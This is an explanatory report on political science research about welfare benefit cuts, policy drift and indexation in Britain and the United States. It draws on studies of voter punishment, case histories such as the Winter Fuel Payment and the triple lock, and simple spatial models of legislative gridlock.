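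They also considered the objection that politicians only make cuts they expect to get away with. If so, the most politically dangerous cuts never happen, so they are missing from the data. But this does not explain why voters failed to reward expansions, which politicians have good reason to make as popular as they can.

### Why the studies disagree

Voters' reaction to a reform can show up in polls but fade before the next election. Lee's group measured support in the year after a reform, while an election may come several years later, when voters are thinking about the economy or a new party leader. Ahrens and Bandau suggest this as a possible explanation. If they are right, a government that makes a cut loses popularity for a while but doesn't lose office over it.

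The findings can also depend on how researchers measure cuts. Many earlier studies used the replacement rate, which is a benefit as a percentage of an average worker's wage. Suppose the invented disability benefit pays 100 a month and the average monthly wage is 200, so the replacement rate is 50%. If the average wage rises to 220 and nobody changes the benefit, the rate falls to about 45%. A researcher using this measure would record a loss of generosity, although no government had made a cut.

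Measuring cuts by falls in replacement rates mixes drift with enacted cuts. If voters punish cuts but overlook drift, combining them will make the punishment for cuts look smaller than it is. Lee and colleagues add that replacement rates tend to fall when wages are growing, which is also when voters reward governments for a good economy. Using social spending as the measure creates the opposite problem, because spending rises in a recession as more people claim benefits, even if the rules stay the same.

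Better measures of reform do not fully resolve the disagreement, because Ahrens and Bandau also counted legislative reforms and found no clear effect on votes. But their reform data covered only five countries, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

Some voters may not object to cuts. For *The Welfare State or the Economy?*, Giger and Nelson used a 2008 survey of 13 western European countries. Nearly three-quarters of respondents wanted the government to reduce income differences, but many of them also thought that social benefits strained the economy too much. Only about a quarter of the sample favoured redistribution and saw no such strain. In the eight countries whose governments had recently made cuts, this group's odds of having voted for a governing party were about 16% lower than those of supporters of redistribution who did see a strain. In the five countries without cuts,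 the odds were 8% lower, which was not statistically significant. Giger and Nelson concluded that only this group punishes cuts, but the difference between 16% and 8% is within the margin of error.

Concern about public debt can make a cut seem acceptable. In a British survey experiment from December 2012, Marx and Schumacher asked people to choose between reducing the deficit and protecting the living standards of the unemployed. Among people who received no extra information, 58% chose deficit reduction. The share was 49% among those told that unemployment would reach a record high, but it was higher among those who were also warned about debt.

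Voters may also change their minds to agree with their party. In December 2020 Finland's centre-left government decided to phase out a rule that let older workers who lost their jobs draw earnings-related unemployment benefit until retirement. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa (2025), in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, surveyed the same people three months before the decision and two months after it. Most of the government's voters had opposed the cut, but they became considerably more supportive once their parties had adopted it. But the analysis included only people who preferred the same party in both surveys, so it doesn't show how many voters a government loses by making a cut.

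### Does any study separate erosion from cuts?

Several studies record changes to indexation separately, but none measures whether voters punish these changes less than visible cuts. Jensen, Arndt and colleagues (2018) came closest in *Policy instruments and welfare state reform*. They classified 1,030 changes to pensions and unemployment benefits in Britain, Denmark, Finland and Germany between 1974 and 2014 by how visible each was to voters. They counted a change in the nominal amount as clearly visible and a change in the indexation rule as clearly invisible, but admitted that such a ranking is partly arbitrary.

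Governments tended to hide cuts, especially to pensions. Changes to the nominal amount made up 55% of British pension expansions and 78% of Danish ones, and were more than three times as common among expansions as among cuts in both countries. In Britain, the four least visible kinds of change were 1.8 times as common among pension cuts as among pension expansions. British governments cut unemployment benefits more openly, with more than a fifth of those cuts reducing the nominal amount. This suggests that politicians expect voters to punish visible cuts to pensions more heavily than visible cuts to unemployment benefits. Jensen and colleagues left the question of whether voters actually do so to later research.

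Ahrens and Bandau tested visible changes separately and again found no consistent effect. But one of their measures of visible change combined how long people could claim benefits with replacement rates, which also fall when wages outgrow a frozen benefit, so it included some drift.

Hacker's criticism of counting only changes in the law also applies to the reform data. Lee's study counts the weakening of an indexation rule as a cut, but may record no change for a year in which an unindexed benefit lost 8% of its value. To compare the political damage governments suffer from drift and from cuts, researchers would need to measure drift and cuts in the same unit, such as the money each claimant lost that year.

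### The Winter Fuel Payment

Individual cases show erosion in more detail, but they cannot prove that the form of a loss determined the reaction to it, because the losses also differed in size, in who suffered them and in what else was happening at the time. Famous cases are also a biased sample, since a cut that nobody protested is unlikely to become famous.

Britain's Winter Fuel Payment has been both eroded and cut. Tony Blair's Labour government introduced it in 1997 to help pensioners with heating costs, and by the winter of 2000–01 it was worth £200 per household. A higher rate of £300 for households with someone aged 80 or over followed in 2003. Governments sometimes added temporary amounts, but the basic £200 never rose. Consumer prices rose by a little over 80% between 2000 and 2024, so the payment lost about 45% of its value. To keep up with prices, it would have had to be around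 £365 in 2024, about £165 a year more than households got.

In July 2024 the new Labour chancellor, Rachel Reeves, limited the winter fuel payment to pensioners who received Pension Credit or certain other means-tested benefits. More than nine million pensioners in England and Wales lost it. A typical household under 80 lost £200, not much more than it was already losing to inflation, but the cut provoked a far stronger reaction than inflation had. Charities and unions campaigned against the change, and the opposition forced a vote in the House of Commons that September, which the government won by 348 to 228. Labour politicians blamed the policy for heavy losses in the local elections of May 2025. The following month Reeves restored the payment for pensioners with incomes of up to £35,000, about nine million people.

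The government restored the payment at £200 and £300. Within a year, the campaign had reversed most of the cut but recovered none of the value the payment had lost since 2000.

This is good evidence that people react differently to the two kinds of loss, because the programme was the same and the sums were similar. But the losses came at very different speeds. Erosion had increased each household's loss by an average of about £7 a year, while the restriction took £200 before a single winter. The restriction also ended payments to people with modest incomes, including many who were entitled to Pension Credit but had never claimed it. A sudden £200 loss from a surge in prices might have angered them too.

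It is harder to say how many votes Labour lost because of the cut. The party won about a third of the vote in July 2024 and was below a quarter in many polls by May 2025. During those months it also raised employers' National Insurance contributions, extended inheritance tax on farms and proposed cuts to disability benefits. In Lee's study, the average British pension cut lowered the government's support by 1.2 points, a small part of Labour's fall of around ten. The Winter Fuel decision probably lost Labour more support than an average cut would have, but the polls don't measure its effect separately from that of everything else the government did.

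### The 75p pension rise

In April 2000 the basic state pension for a single person rose by 75p a week, from £66.75 to £67.50. The 1.1% rise matched the previous September's inflation rate, so the pension kept its value against prices. But earnings were growing several times as fast, and since the 1980 change the government had not had to raise the pension in line with them. Pensioners were angry, and their groups treated the 75p as an insult. At Labour's conference in September 2000, delegates defied the party leadership and voted to restore the earnings link.

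The case counts against the idea that people object only when the nominal amount falls. Under indexation, pensioners got a new figure every year, and in a year of low inflation the increase was small enough to ridicule. A complete freeze on an obscure allowance might have attracted less attention because nobody would have had to announce it.

Compensation did not end the complaints either. The 75p pension rise was worth £39 over a year. Most pensioner households gained more when the government doubled the Winter Fuel Payment from £100 to £200 between the winters of 1999–2000 and 2000–01. The £5 rise followed in 2001, the year of a general election.

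### Two American lapses

Like drift, a lapse removes a protection without a vote to cut it, but it does so on a date known in advance. Two recent American lapses provoked very different reactions.

In March 2021 Congress expanded the Child Tax Credit for one year. It raised the maximum from $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones, and made the full credit available to parents who earned too little to pay income tax. From July to December the government paid half of the credit in monthly instalments, which reached the families of about 60 million children. Democrats wanted to extend the expansion but needed the votes of all 50 of their senators. In December Joe Manchin of West Virginia announced he would not support the bill to extend it, and the expansion ended.

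A family with a four-year-old and an eight-year-old lost up to $2,600 a year, and the poorest families could lose more. Child poverty, by a Census Bureau measure that counts tax credits, rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022, partly because other pandemic payments also ended. Children's advocates protested, but there was no broad backlash.

The enhanced health insurance subsidies began in the same 2021 law. They reduced premiums for people who bought insurance through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, and in 2022 Congress extended them until the end of 2025. As that date approached, Senate Democrats refused to support a government funding bill unless Republicans agreed to continue the subsidies. The government shut down on October 1, 2025, and stayed closed for 43 days, the longest shutdown in American history up to then. It reopened after some Democrats accepted the promise of a separate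 vote. In December, 51 senators voted for a three-year extension, short of the 60 votes needed, and the subsidies lapsed. The House passed its own three-year extension in January 2026, after the new premiums had taken effect.

The health research organisation KFF had estimated that the average subsidised customer's yearly premium payments would rise from $888 to $1,904. About 23 million people signed up for marketplace plans for 2026, roughly a million fewer than a year earlier. The drop in sign-ups understates the loss of coverage, because some people sign up but don't pay, and others move to cheaper plans with higher deductibles.

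The lapse of the monthly Child Tax Credit payments took more money from a typical family and affected more people than the lapse of the health insurance subsidies, but it caused a smaller political fight. Neither lapse involved a vote to cut, so the absence of a vote cannot explain the difference. The monthly payments had lasted only six months, whereas the subsidies had lasted almost five years, long enough for people to treat the lower premiums as normal. People who bought insurance also saw the higher price when they went to renew.

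Party politics probably mattered at least as much. In 2021 the party that wanted to keep the benefit controlled the White House and Congress, so campaigning against the lapse would have drawn attention to its own failure. In 2025 it was in opposition, could blame the Republicans and had enough senators to block a funding bill. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences was decisive, but they suggest that a lapse becomes a scandal more easily when an opposition party has something to gain from it.

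### When erosion is fast

Inflation in the United States peaked at 9.1% in June 2022, and people plainly noticed. *Inflation and Incumbent Support* (Aytaç, McDowell and Steinberg, 2025) tested whether inflation hurt the governing party by varying the order of questions in a survey just before the 2024 presidential election. Some respondents described how much prices had risen before rating the Biden administration, and others rated it first. Average approval was 4.2 out of 10 among those who described prices first and 4.7 among the rest. Democrats and independents accounted for the difference. Republicans' ratings did not change, probably because most already gave the lowest possible score.

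The experiment does not show that voters punish a government for leaving a benefit frozen. People who dislike inflation may be thinking of grocery prices, and they may punish even a government that has raised every benefit in line with inflation. In Lee's British models, higher inflation was unexpectedly associated with slightly higher support for the government the next year, which is a reason to be cautious about both the models and the assumption that inflation reduces support.

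Britain provides more direct evidence that fast erosion can force a government to act. In March 2022 Rishi Sunak declined to raise benefits in line with inflation, but in May he announced that about eight million households on means-tested benefits would receive £650 each. In October Liz Truss, then prime minister, would not promise to raise benefits in line with prices the following April. Conservative MPs, including the cabinet minister Penny Mordaunt, objected publicly. In November Sunak, who had replaced Truss, confirmed the full increase of 10.1%.

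In the United States, inflation reduced the real value of the federal minimum wage by about 15% between January 2021 and December 2023, and Congress did not raise it. The comparison with Britain is imperfect, because only about 1% of American hourly workers earned the federal minimum or less by 2023 and employers were raising low wages quickly. But unlike Congress, British ministers also had to announce a new figure every year, which gave their critics a decision to attack.

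## When does drift provoke organised opposition and reform?

People who lose from drift sometimes organise against it, and Congress has occasionally rewritten a drifting law after years of such pressure. Galvin and Hacker studied these losers and how their responses change later politics, whereas most research on drift has concentrated on the winners, who gain when nobody updates a rule.

### How the losers respond

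Galvin and Hacker start from four attributes of drift and expect a typical response to each.

| Attribute of drift | Expected response |
|---|---|
| The rule stays in force | Losers turn to states, courts or agencies and build new policies around it |
| Its effects change | Groups that grew up around the rule lose money or members and have to adapt |
| New problems appear | New groups form to represent the people affected |
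| The change is slow and attracts little attention | Responses also come slowly, often after the choices have narrowed |

Critics who cannot change a rule have reason to seek remedies elsewhere, but the rule still limits what they can do. For example, critics of a federal law can turn to a state legislature, but the federal law may forbid the best remedy. Galvin and Hacker therefore expect workarounds to be second-best and to cause problems of their own. They also expect older groups with a stake in the original rule to quarrel with newer groups, which mostly represent people the rule serves badly.

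They tested these expectations on four American policies, two that had contracted and two that had expanded. Congress had passed a major reform of one policy in each pair.

| | Major reform | No major reform |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction | Health insurance | Labour law |
| Expansion | Cash welfare | Disability insurance |

Galvin and Hacker picked two cases with reform and two without, so the even split is not evidence of how often drift ends in reform. They also chose long, consequential cases that other scholars had studied closely, which probably leaves out drift that nobody noticed or resisted. In their 2019 draft, they acknowledged that the four cases could be at most a strong test of whether the argument was plausible.

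### Labour law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, or Wagner Act, protects the right of most private-sector workers to form unions and bargain with their employers. Congress has revised it only twice, most recently in 1959. Under the Act, workers organise one workplace or group of workplaces at a time, and a union needs majority support in each. Employers who interfere in union elections face negligible penalties. These rules suit a car plant with thousands of workers better than a fast-food chain whose restaurants belong to hundreds of owners.

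About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1940s. The share had fallen to 6.4% by 2018 and to 5.9% by 2025, the latter figure according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). Unions tried repeatedly to have the law updated. Their bills had majority support in both houses of Congress in 1992 and 1994, but opponents blocked them with a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 Senate votes to end.

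States could not easily fill the gap. The Supreme Court has long held that the Wagner Act stops states from regulating anything even "arguably" within its scope. In 2025, when the federal board that enforces the Act had too few members to decide cases, New York and California passed laws that let their own labour boards take on private-sector disputes. A federal court blocked New York's law that November, as Eron and Wiles reported in *New York State's Effort to Replace the NLRB Is Enjoined* (2025). Another court blocked most of California's a month later, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Wins Court Order Blocking California’s New Labor Board Law* (2025).

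States have wide freedom to pass employment laws, which set minimum standards for all workers and often let individuals sue. Such laws have multiplied since the 1960s as unions have shrunk. New organisations called worker centres campaigned for these laws. The centres mainly help people whom unions find hard to organise or whom the Wagner Act excludes, such as day labourers, domestic workers and recent immigrants. They cannot bargain on behalf of a workforce as a union does, so they rely more on protests, boycotts and lobbying.

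Unions adapted as well. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, created Working America, an affiliate with more than three million members who pay no dues. The Service Employees International Union organised and paid for the Fight for $15, which began in 2012 when fast-food workers in New York went on strike for $15 an hour and a union. In 2016 California and New York passed laws to raise their minimum wages to $15 in stages, and other states followed. But only 1.8% of workers in restaurants and bars belonged to a union in 2025. As Galvin and Hacker would expect, the campaign won higher minimum wages, which state legislatures could grant, but made little progress on unionisation, which depended on the Wagner Act.

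The workarounds created new problems. A worker who gets a higher wage by law has less reason to join a union. Some union contracts send grievances to private arbitration, so members can lose rights that state employment law gives other workers. Employment laws bring in no dues or members, so the people they protect have struggled to defend them. Unions and worker centres also compete for money, particularly since court rulings and state laws stopped unions from charging fees to many of the non-members they represent.

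It is hard to say how much of the unions' decline the outdated law caused, because membership has fallen in most rich countries, including some with very different labour laws. American public-sector workers offer a rough comparison. The Wagner Act does not cover them, so states can write their own rules. In 2025, 32.9% of public-sector workers belonged to unions, which is consistent with the idea that the old law held private-sector unions back. However, a city government can't move its schools abroad and has no competitors to undercut it, so public-sector unions would probably have done better under any law.

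### Health insurance

Private health coverage had been shrinking since around 1980, and the decline sped up after 2000. By 2007 the share of workers insured through their employers had dropped by almost another 10 percentage points. The groups that had long campaigned for wider coverage were cautious about replacing the existing system. Industrial unions did not want to lose the good insurance they had negotiated for their members, and groups such as AARP opposed reforms that might disrupt their own members' coverage. New groups of doctors, nurses and online activists wanted the government to insure everyone. Service workers' unions also saw little value in a system that worked best for people with stable, well-paid jobs.

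Galvin and Hacker put more weight on what happened to the groups that had gained from drift. Insurers, drug companies, hospitals and doctors had all resisted earlier reforms. By the late 2000s most small employers had stopped offering coverage and most large ones insured their own workers, so insurers were losing business. Hospitals were treating more patients who couldn't pay, and drug companies worried that fewer people would be able to afford their products.

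Insurers had also become less hostile to expanding public spending on health care as they began to profit from it. Conservatives had opened Medicare and Medicaid to private plans to limit the government's role, and insurers made money from those plans. The campaign for universal government insurance could put them out of business if it succeeded, so a moderate reform that they had helped to design looked safer than continued resistance.

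In 2006, Massachusetts provided a model for national health insurance reform. Federal law probably prevented the state from making employers provide insurance, so it required individuals to obtain coverage instead, an idea from policy experts on the right. A Democratic legislature and a Republican governor agreed on the plan. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 used the same requirement and built on workplace insurance. After moderate Democrats threatened a filibuster, the Act's supporters dropped a proposed public insurance plan that would have competed with private ones.

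The 2008 election was at least as important as any of this. Democrats won the presidency, soon had 60 votes in the Senate, and passed the Affordable Care Act without any Republican votes. Galvin and Hacker accept that the election mattered but argue that it cannot explain what the law contained. The failure of Clinton's plan gives them some support, because Democrats also controlled the White House and Congress in 1993, but much of the industry fought the plan with determination. However, Democrats had fewer senators then, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the industry's change of mind. There is stronger evidence that drift shaped the reform than that it brought the reform about.

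### Two programmes that grew

Aid to Families with Dependent Children began in 1935 as a small programme for poor single mothers, most of them white. The number of families receiving it more than tripled between 1962 and 1982, and by 1995 it had quintupled. The programme grew as more children were born to unmarried parents, Black families moved to northern cities where unskilled jobs were disappearing, and campaigners encouraged people to claim. Congress made small changes but left the programme's structure alone. Democrats controlled the House of Representatives from 1955 to 1995 and could block large cuts. Conservatives also faced voters who liked penalties for parents who did not work but disliked the harm these did to children.

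Critics of the programme turned to the states. By President Clinton's first term, 43 states had federal permission to depart from the usual rules. Wisconsin replaced the programme with one that limited how long people could claim and helped them find jobs. In Washington, Robert Rector of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, helped unite social conservatives who blamed welfare for the decline of marriage with fiscal conservatives who objected to its cost. The programme's defenders were much weaker. The recipients' own campaign group, the National Welfare Rights Organization, had gone bankrupt in 1975. Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, and two years later Clinton signed the law that replaced the programme with the TANF block grant.

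Galvin and Hacker class this as expansion, but drift was also shrinking the programme's payments. States set the payments and mostly failed to raise them in line with prices, so in a typical state they lost roughly half their value between 1970 and the mid-1990s. Congress responded to the growing number of claimants by creating a fixed grant, but did nothing to restore the payments. The grant then lost about half its value too. The rising caseload had worried well-organised conservatives, while the falling payments hurt poor mothers, who no longer had a national organisation.

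Social Security Disability Insurance, which Congress created in 1956, has had no comparable reform. The share of adults receiving it rose from 0.18% in 1957 to 4.7% in 2016, as the workforce aged, more women worked long enough to qualify, and men with little education found it harder to get jobs. As the programme grew, more organisations gained a stake in it, including disability lawyers and charities for people with particular conditions. Business groups opposed it at first but mostly lost interest, since the cost was spread thinly over everyone who paid the payroll tax.

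Other campaigners wanted disabled people to have rights at work as well as benefits. An alliance of disability activists and small-government conservatives secured the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which bans discrimination and makes employers accommodate disabled workers. To receive disability insurance, however, people must show that they cannot work, and employers' lawyers have argued that anyone who has done so is not entitled to accommodation at work.

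Disability insurance is the least convincing of the four examples of drift. In 1984 Congress made it harder to remove people from the programme and ordered new standards for judging claims. Officials then gave more weight to pain and mental illness, and by the mid-2000s more than half of recipients had a mental or musculoskeletal condition. Some of the programme's growth therefore came from new legislation and reinterpretation, which Galvin and Hacker's definition of drift excludes. The pressure for reform has also eased. In 2019 the programme's trustees expected its fund to cover full benefits until 2052, 20 years longer than they had projected the year before.

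### Why correction comes late

In the earlier example of a 100-member chamber, 55 supporters could not raise the disability benefit because they needed 60 votes. That example assumed that nobody would change their vote, but a member who blocks an increase when the benefit has lost a tenth of its value may accept one when it has lost half. Political scientists study this with spatial models, which place policies and lawmakers' preferences along a line. Galvin and Hacker use the idea to explain how drift can make reform possible even when lawmakers' preferences stay the same.

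Suppose the benefit's generosity can range from 0 to 10. The median lawmaker wants it to be 5, and a group of opponents with enough votes to block any bill wants 4. Everyone prefers whichever value is closer to the one they want. The benefit starts at 5 and becomes less generous as prices rise.

When the benefit has fallen to 4.2, it is 0.2 above the opponents' preferred level of 4. They will reject any increase because it would move the benefit further from that level. The same is true at any point between 5 and 4, so no increase can pass in this range, which political scientists call the gridlock interval.

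Once the benefit drops below 4, the opponents also think it is too low. At 3.5 it is 0.5 short of what they want, so they will accept anything up to 4.5, which is equally far away on the other side. At 3 they will accept 5. If the current value is q, and q is below 4, the median lawmaker can get an increase to

x = 5 or 8 − q, whichever is lower

| Value of the benefit | Values the opponents accept | Value after a vote |
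|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 3.8 to 4.2 | 4.2 (no change) |
| 3.9 | 3.9 to 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 |

If the benefit loses 0.1 a year, supporters have to wait more than ten years for any increase and 20 years for a full one. Holding out for the full increase doesn't raise the long-run average, because prices keep rising afterwards. If supporters always wait until the benefit falls to 3.5, it moves between 4.5 and 3.5 and averages 4. If they always wait until it falls to 3, it moves between 5 and 3, which also averages 4. Either way, the opponents get what they want on average over the long run. Slower inflation would lengthen each cycle but leave the average at 4, so the supporters can do better only by stopping the erosion altogether.

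The pattern of long declines and sudden increases resembles the history of the federal minimum wage up to 2009. But the model depends on strong assumptions. It lets the median lawmaker make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the opponents. If the opponents could bargain, they would hold out for something closer to 4. The model also assumes that the opponents know how far the benefit has fallen, consider only the current vote, and accept an offer that leaves them no worse off.

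The model also has only one issue, whereas lawmakers trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. Congress last voted to raise the minimum wage in 2007, in a bill that also funded the Iraq war and cut taxes for small businesses.

The model's most important assumption is that opponents want the benefit to be worth more than 0. If they wanted it to be 0, they would welcome every further loss, and the gridlock interval would run from 5 to 0. No amount of erosion would persuade them to accept an increase. This may partly explain why the federal minimum wage has gone so long without a rise, since some of its opponents would prefer to have no minimum wage.

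### When drift weakens the people who oppose it

The model also keeps everyone's preferences fixed while the benefit erodes. Drift can change those preferences by weakening the groups that reward or punish lawmakers. Suppose the benefit's recipients lose their main campaign group, and the blocking senators, who no longer fear it, come to want a benefit of 3 instead of 4. With the benefit at 3.5, they would previously have accepted an increase to 4.5. Now they will accept none, because the benefit is above the level they want. If their preferred level keeps falling as fast as the benefit does, they will never accept an increase.

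Labour law is the clearest real example. As unions lose members, they lose the dues and votes they need to get the law updated, so employers can more easily keep it as it is. The history partly supports this. In 1978, when about a fifth of private-sector workers were in unions, a labour law bill won 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the number needed to end a filibuster. In 2009 Democrats had about as many senators as in 1978, but unions had lost most of their private-sector strength, and their main bill, the Employee Free Choice Act, never came to a vote in the Senate. But the filibuster had stopped unions from updating the law in 1978 while they were still strong, so weakness cannot explain that first defeat. Their later decline made it harder to try again.

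In 2015, the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver argued more hopefully that a policy can produce effects that build pressure to change it. They called this self-undermining feedback and described three ways it can happen. A policy may impose unexpected losses on organised groups, politicians may exploit voters' dislike of losses, or people may develop new alternatives that make change look practical. Health insurance fits the first and third especially well, since the industry began to lose money and Massachusetts had shown that a different system could work.

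Neither process got far in labour law. Heavy losses destroyed much of the unions' ability to respond, and employers had little reason to want change. The Wagner Act also prevented most state experiments that might have served as models for a national law. The Congress that passed the Affordable Care Act left labour law alone, even though drift had hurt unions at least as much as it had hurt the campaigners for health reform. Who bears the losses therefore seems to matter more than their size. Drift is more likely to end in reform when it begins to hurt people who are still powerful, including some who used to benefit from it.

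Mortgage lending, which Galvin and Hacker examined more briefly, supports this. Into the 1970s, lenders treated women as riskier borrowers than men and often refused them loans, partly because they expected women to stop working when they had children. These practices made less sense as more women took paid jobs. The National Organization for Women and other feminist groups challenged them through lawsuits, lobbying and complaints to regulators, and in 1974 Congress banned sex discrimination in lending. Women's growing employment had made the old rules outdated, but it had also given women more money and independence, so this drift did not weaken its opponents the way drift weakened the unions.

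Even in labour law, unions still have allies despite their decline. In June 2026 the House passed the Faster Labor Contracts Act by 230 votes to 193, with the support of 20 Republicans. Its backers had collected the 218 signatures needed to force a vote over the Republican leadership's objections, according to CBS News' *House passes pro-union bill after 20 Republicans defy party, in latest move* (2026). Newly unionised workers wait an average of 465 days for a first contract, according to NPR's *House approves labor-friendly bill with support from 20 Republicans* (2026). The bill would let federal mediators step in after 90 days and would send the dispute to arbitration soon afterwards if mediation failed.

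Galvin and Hacker had expected labour law to keep drifting until a more left-leaning Democratic Party won a large national majority, so a vote like this in a Republican House is surprising. But the bill is narrow. It would help workers who have already formed a union, but it would not make forming one easier or give states more freedom to write their own rules. It was still pending in the Senate at the end of July (Vafai, 2026, *Employers Stall Labor Contracts for Years. A New Bill Could Change That*), and opponents there can use the filibuster, which defeated the unions in 1978.

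## What keeps a protection from drifting?

A protection is safest from drift when it keeps its effect even if lawmakers do nothing, because its opponents then have to pass a bill to weaken it. In the earlier example of a 100-member chamber where a bill takes 60 votes, the type of rule determines how many supporters a benefit needs.

| Type of rule | What happens if no bill can pass | Votes needed to keep its real value |
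|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | It falls as prices rise | 60 |
| Amount linked to prices | It keeps its real value | 41 |
| Amount with an expiry date | It ends | 60 |
| Amount set by an agency | The agency decides | 41, if the agency wants to maintain it |

In *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs*, Weaver (2011) likewise argues that people who want an automatic pension rule to run as planned need only block changes to it. Yet the rules in that study were meant to hold pensions down, and politicians often overrode them. In 2008, a year before an election, Germany's governing parties raised pensions by 1.1% instead of the 0.46% the formula would have given. Rules that raise benefits are probably harder to override, since suspending them is unpopular.

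### Linking an amount to prices or wages

Before 1975, Social Security benefits rose only when Congress passed a law, according to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*. In 1972 President Richard Nixon signed a bill that made the increases automatic. From 1975, benefits would rise whenever consumer prices had risen by 3% or more, as EBSCO's *Social Security Amendments of 1972* explains. Congress later dropped the 3% condition. The eight automatic increases between 1975 and 1982 together raised a retiree's benefit by 94%.

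Linking benefits to prices adds a lot to their cost in dollars, even though each retiree's benefit costs no more in real terms. Congressional Budget Office forecasts imply that benefits will total about $1.7 trillion in 2026, so each percentage point of increase costs around $17 billion a year.

By the late 1980s, programmes with indexing provisions made up more than a third of the federal budget, even though indexing takes away politicians' chance to vote for a popular increase before an election. Congress had used that chance freely, raising Social Security by 15% in 1970, 10% in 1971 and 20% in 1972. The last increase reached pensioners a month before a presidential election. Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, studied six areas of policy, including food stamps, congressional pay and tax brackets, and concluded that politicians cared even more about avoiding blame than about claiming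 credit. Indexing pensions spares legislators a vote that could anger pensioners if the increase is small or taxpayers if it is large.

Some conservatives had another reason to support indexation. The three increases had together raised benefits by 52%, more than twice the rise in prices since the previous increase in 1968, and these conservatives expected an automatic rule to stop politicians from competing to offer larger increases. All general increases since 1975 have followed the index. Indexation has therefore protected retirees from inflation, but it may also have removed the occasions on which Congress used to raise benefits faster than prices.

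Congress indexed pensions but not the minimum wage, another of Weaver's six areas. Blame avoidance alone doesn't explain the difference, since voters could blame Congress for letting either erode. Perhaps low-paid workers were too poorly organised for their blame to matter much.

At the start of 2026, 19 states had a minimum wage index in operation or due to begin. *68 Cities, Counties, and States Will Raise Minimum Wages on January 1*, from the workers' rights group NELP, counts 20 states with no minimum above the federal rate and eight with a higher one but no index. Of the other 22, Hawaii, Missouri and Rhode Island were raising theirs in fixed steps, which leaves the 19.

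Voters adopted several of these indexes directly. Arizona's Proposition 206 of 2016 raised the minimum wage to $12 by 2020 and linked it to inflation after that, according to Ballotpedia's *Minimum wage increases in 2026*. Alaskans voted in 2024 to raise theirs to $15 in July 2027 and then tie it to prices in Anchorage, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Minimum Wage Tracker*. California's legislature passed its law as a compromise with a union that was seeking a faster rise through a ballot measure. But a legislature can undo such votes. Missouri's voters approved an indexed minimum in 2024, and Republican lawmakers then removed the index, as Martinez Hickey of the Economic Policy Institute reported.

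In January 2026, indexing raised Washington State's minimum wage by 47 cents, to $17.13. The Economic Policy Institute estimated that 333,700 workers would gain a total of $195 million a year, or about $584 each. Employers pay for these increases, though they may pass some of the cost on to customers.

### The triple lock

Britain's triple lock covers the flat-rate parts of the state pension, which account for £131 billion of its £154 billion cost in 2026–27. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (2026) estimates that the government spends £16 billion a year more than it would have if pensions had followed earnings since 2010. The Intergenerational Foundation, a campaign group that wants to replace the triple lock, puts the extra spending at £8 billion for 2025–26, perhaps partly because it starts counting later.

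Both figures are positive because the triple lock does more than prevent erosion. Suppose prices rise by 6% and earnings by 2% in one year, then prices rise by 2% and earnings by 6% in the next. Over the two years, prices and earnings each rise by 8.1%. The pension rises by 6% in both years, or 12.4% in total, so it gains almost 4% on both. That gain is permanent, and every volatile period can add to it.

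According to mallowstreet's *Triple bind*, officials originally expected pension increases to exceed earnings growth by an average of 0.2 percentage points, costing £5.2 billion a year by 2029–30. The Office for Budget Responsibility now expects that annual cost to be £15.5 billion. Pensions Age's *OBR figures prompt calls for govt to review state pension uprating* reported that prices or the 2.5% floor, rather than earnings, had determined the increase in eight of 13 years.

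The government plans to remove this ratchet from April 2030. The pension will still rise by at least the higher of inflation and 2.5%. It will rise by more only if it would otherwise fall below its 2029–30 value relative to earnings. In the two-year example, it would rise by 6% and then 2.5%, ending about half a per cent ahead of earnings. *The Future of the Triple Lock* (Bell, 2026) puts the saving at £50 billion a year by 2050. With inflation at 2%, that is about £31 billion in today's money, within the Institute for Fiscal Studies' range of £5 billion to £40 billion for the cost of keeping the old rule.

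### Reviews and expiry dates

Many protections are not sums of money, so lawmakers cannot tie them to an index, but they can require someone to review them at fixed intervals. Weaver distinguishes between "fail-safes", which adjust a programme unless politicians intervene, and "alarm bells", which only draw attention to a problem. Canada reviews its contributory pension plan every three years. If the review finds a long-term shortfall, smaller inflation increases for pensioners cover half of it and higher contributions cover the rest, unless governments decide otherwise. In the United States, the Social Security trustees report on their programme's shortfall every year, but the government does not have to act or explain why it has not.

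A review also protects only what the law includes in it. In *Statutory review of state pension and benefit rates*, McFadden (2026), the work and pensions secretary, announced that from April 2027 British pensions would rise by 3.9%, in line with earnings, and most other benefits by 3.5%, in line with prices. He left two amounts outside the formal review unchanged: Local Housing Allowance, which limits help with private rents, and the benefit cap, which limits a household's total benefits. A household already at the cap will therefore gain nothing when its other benefits go up.

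An expiry date puts more pressure on lawmakers. Take the earlier model in which a benefit's generosity ranges from 0 to 10 and the median lawmaker wants 5. Let c be the level preferred by opponents who can block any bill. If the benefit is about to expire, blocking its renewal reduces it to 0, so they will accept anything up to 2c, which is as far above their preferred level as 0 is below it. The median lawmaker can therefore get

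x = 5 or 2c, whichever is lower

If a benefit has an expiry date, opponents who want it set at 4 will accept a full update to 5. Those who want 1 will accept at most 2, and those who want no benefit at all will let it end. An expiry date is therefore useful when opponents want a smaller version of the protection, but dangerous when they want to abolish it.

In practice lawmakers often avoid the choice by extending the old rule, as Congress has done with the TANF block grant. In 2006 Congress also renewed a part of the Voting Rights Act that required some states to get federal approval before changing their election rules. The requirement's expiry date had forced a vote, but Congress kept the formula that selected those states using data from 1964 to 1972. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula as out of date, and the requirement lost almost all its effect.

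### Letting an agency update the rule

In *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (2014), the political scientists Steven Callander and Keith Krehbiel modelled why legislators might give an agency the power to revise a policy. Legislators who expect gridlock to stop them from correcting a law may prefer to let an agency correct it, even if the agency's goals differ slightly from their own.

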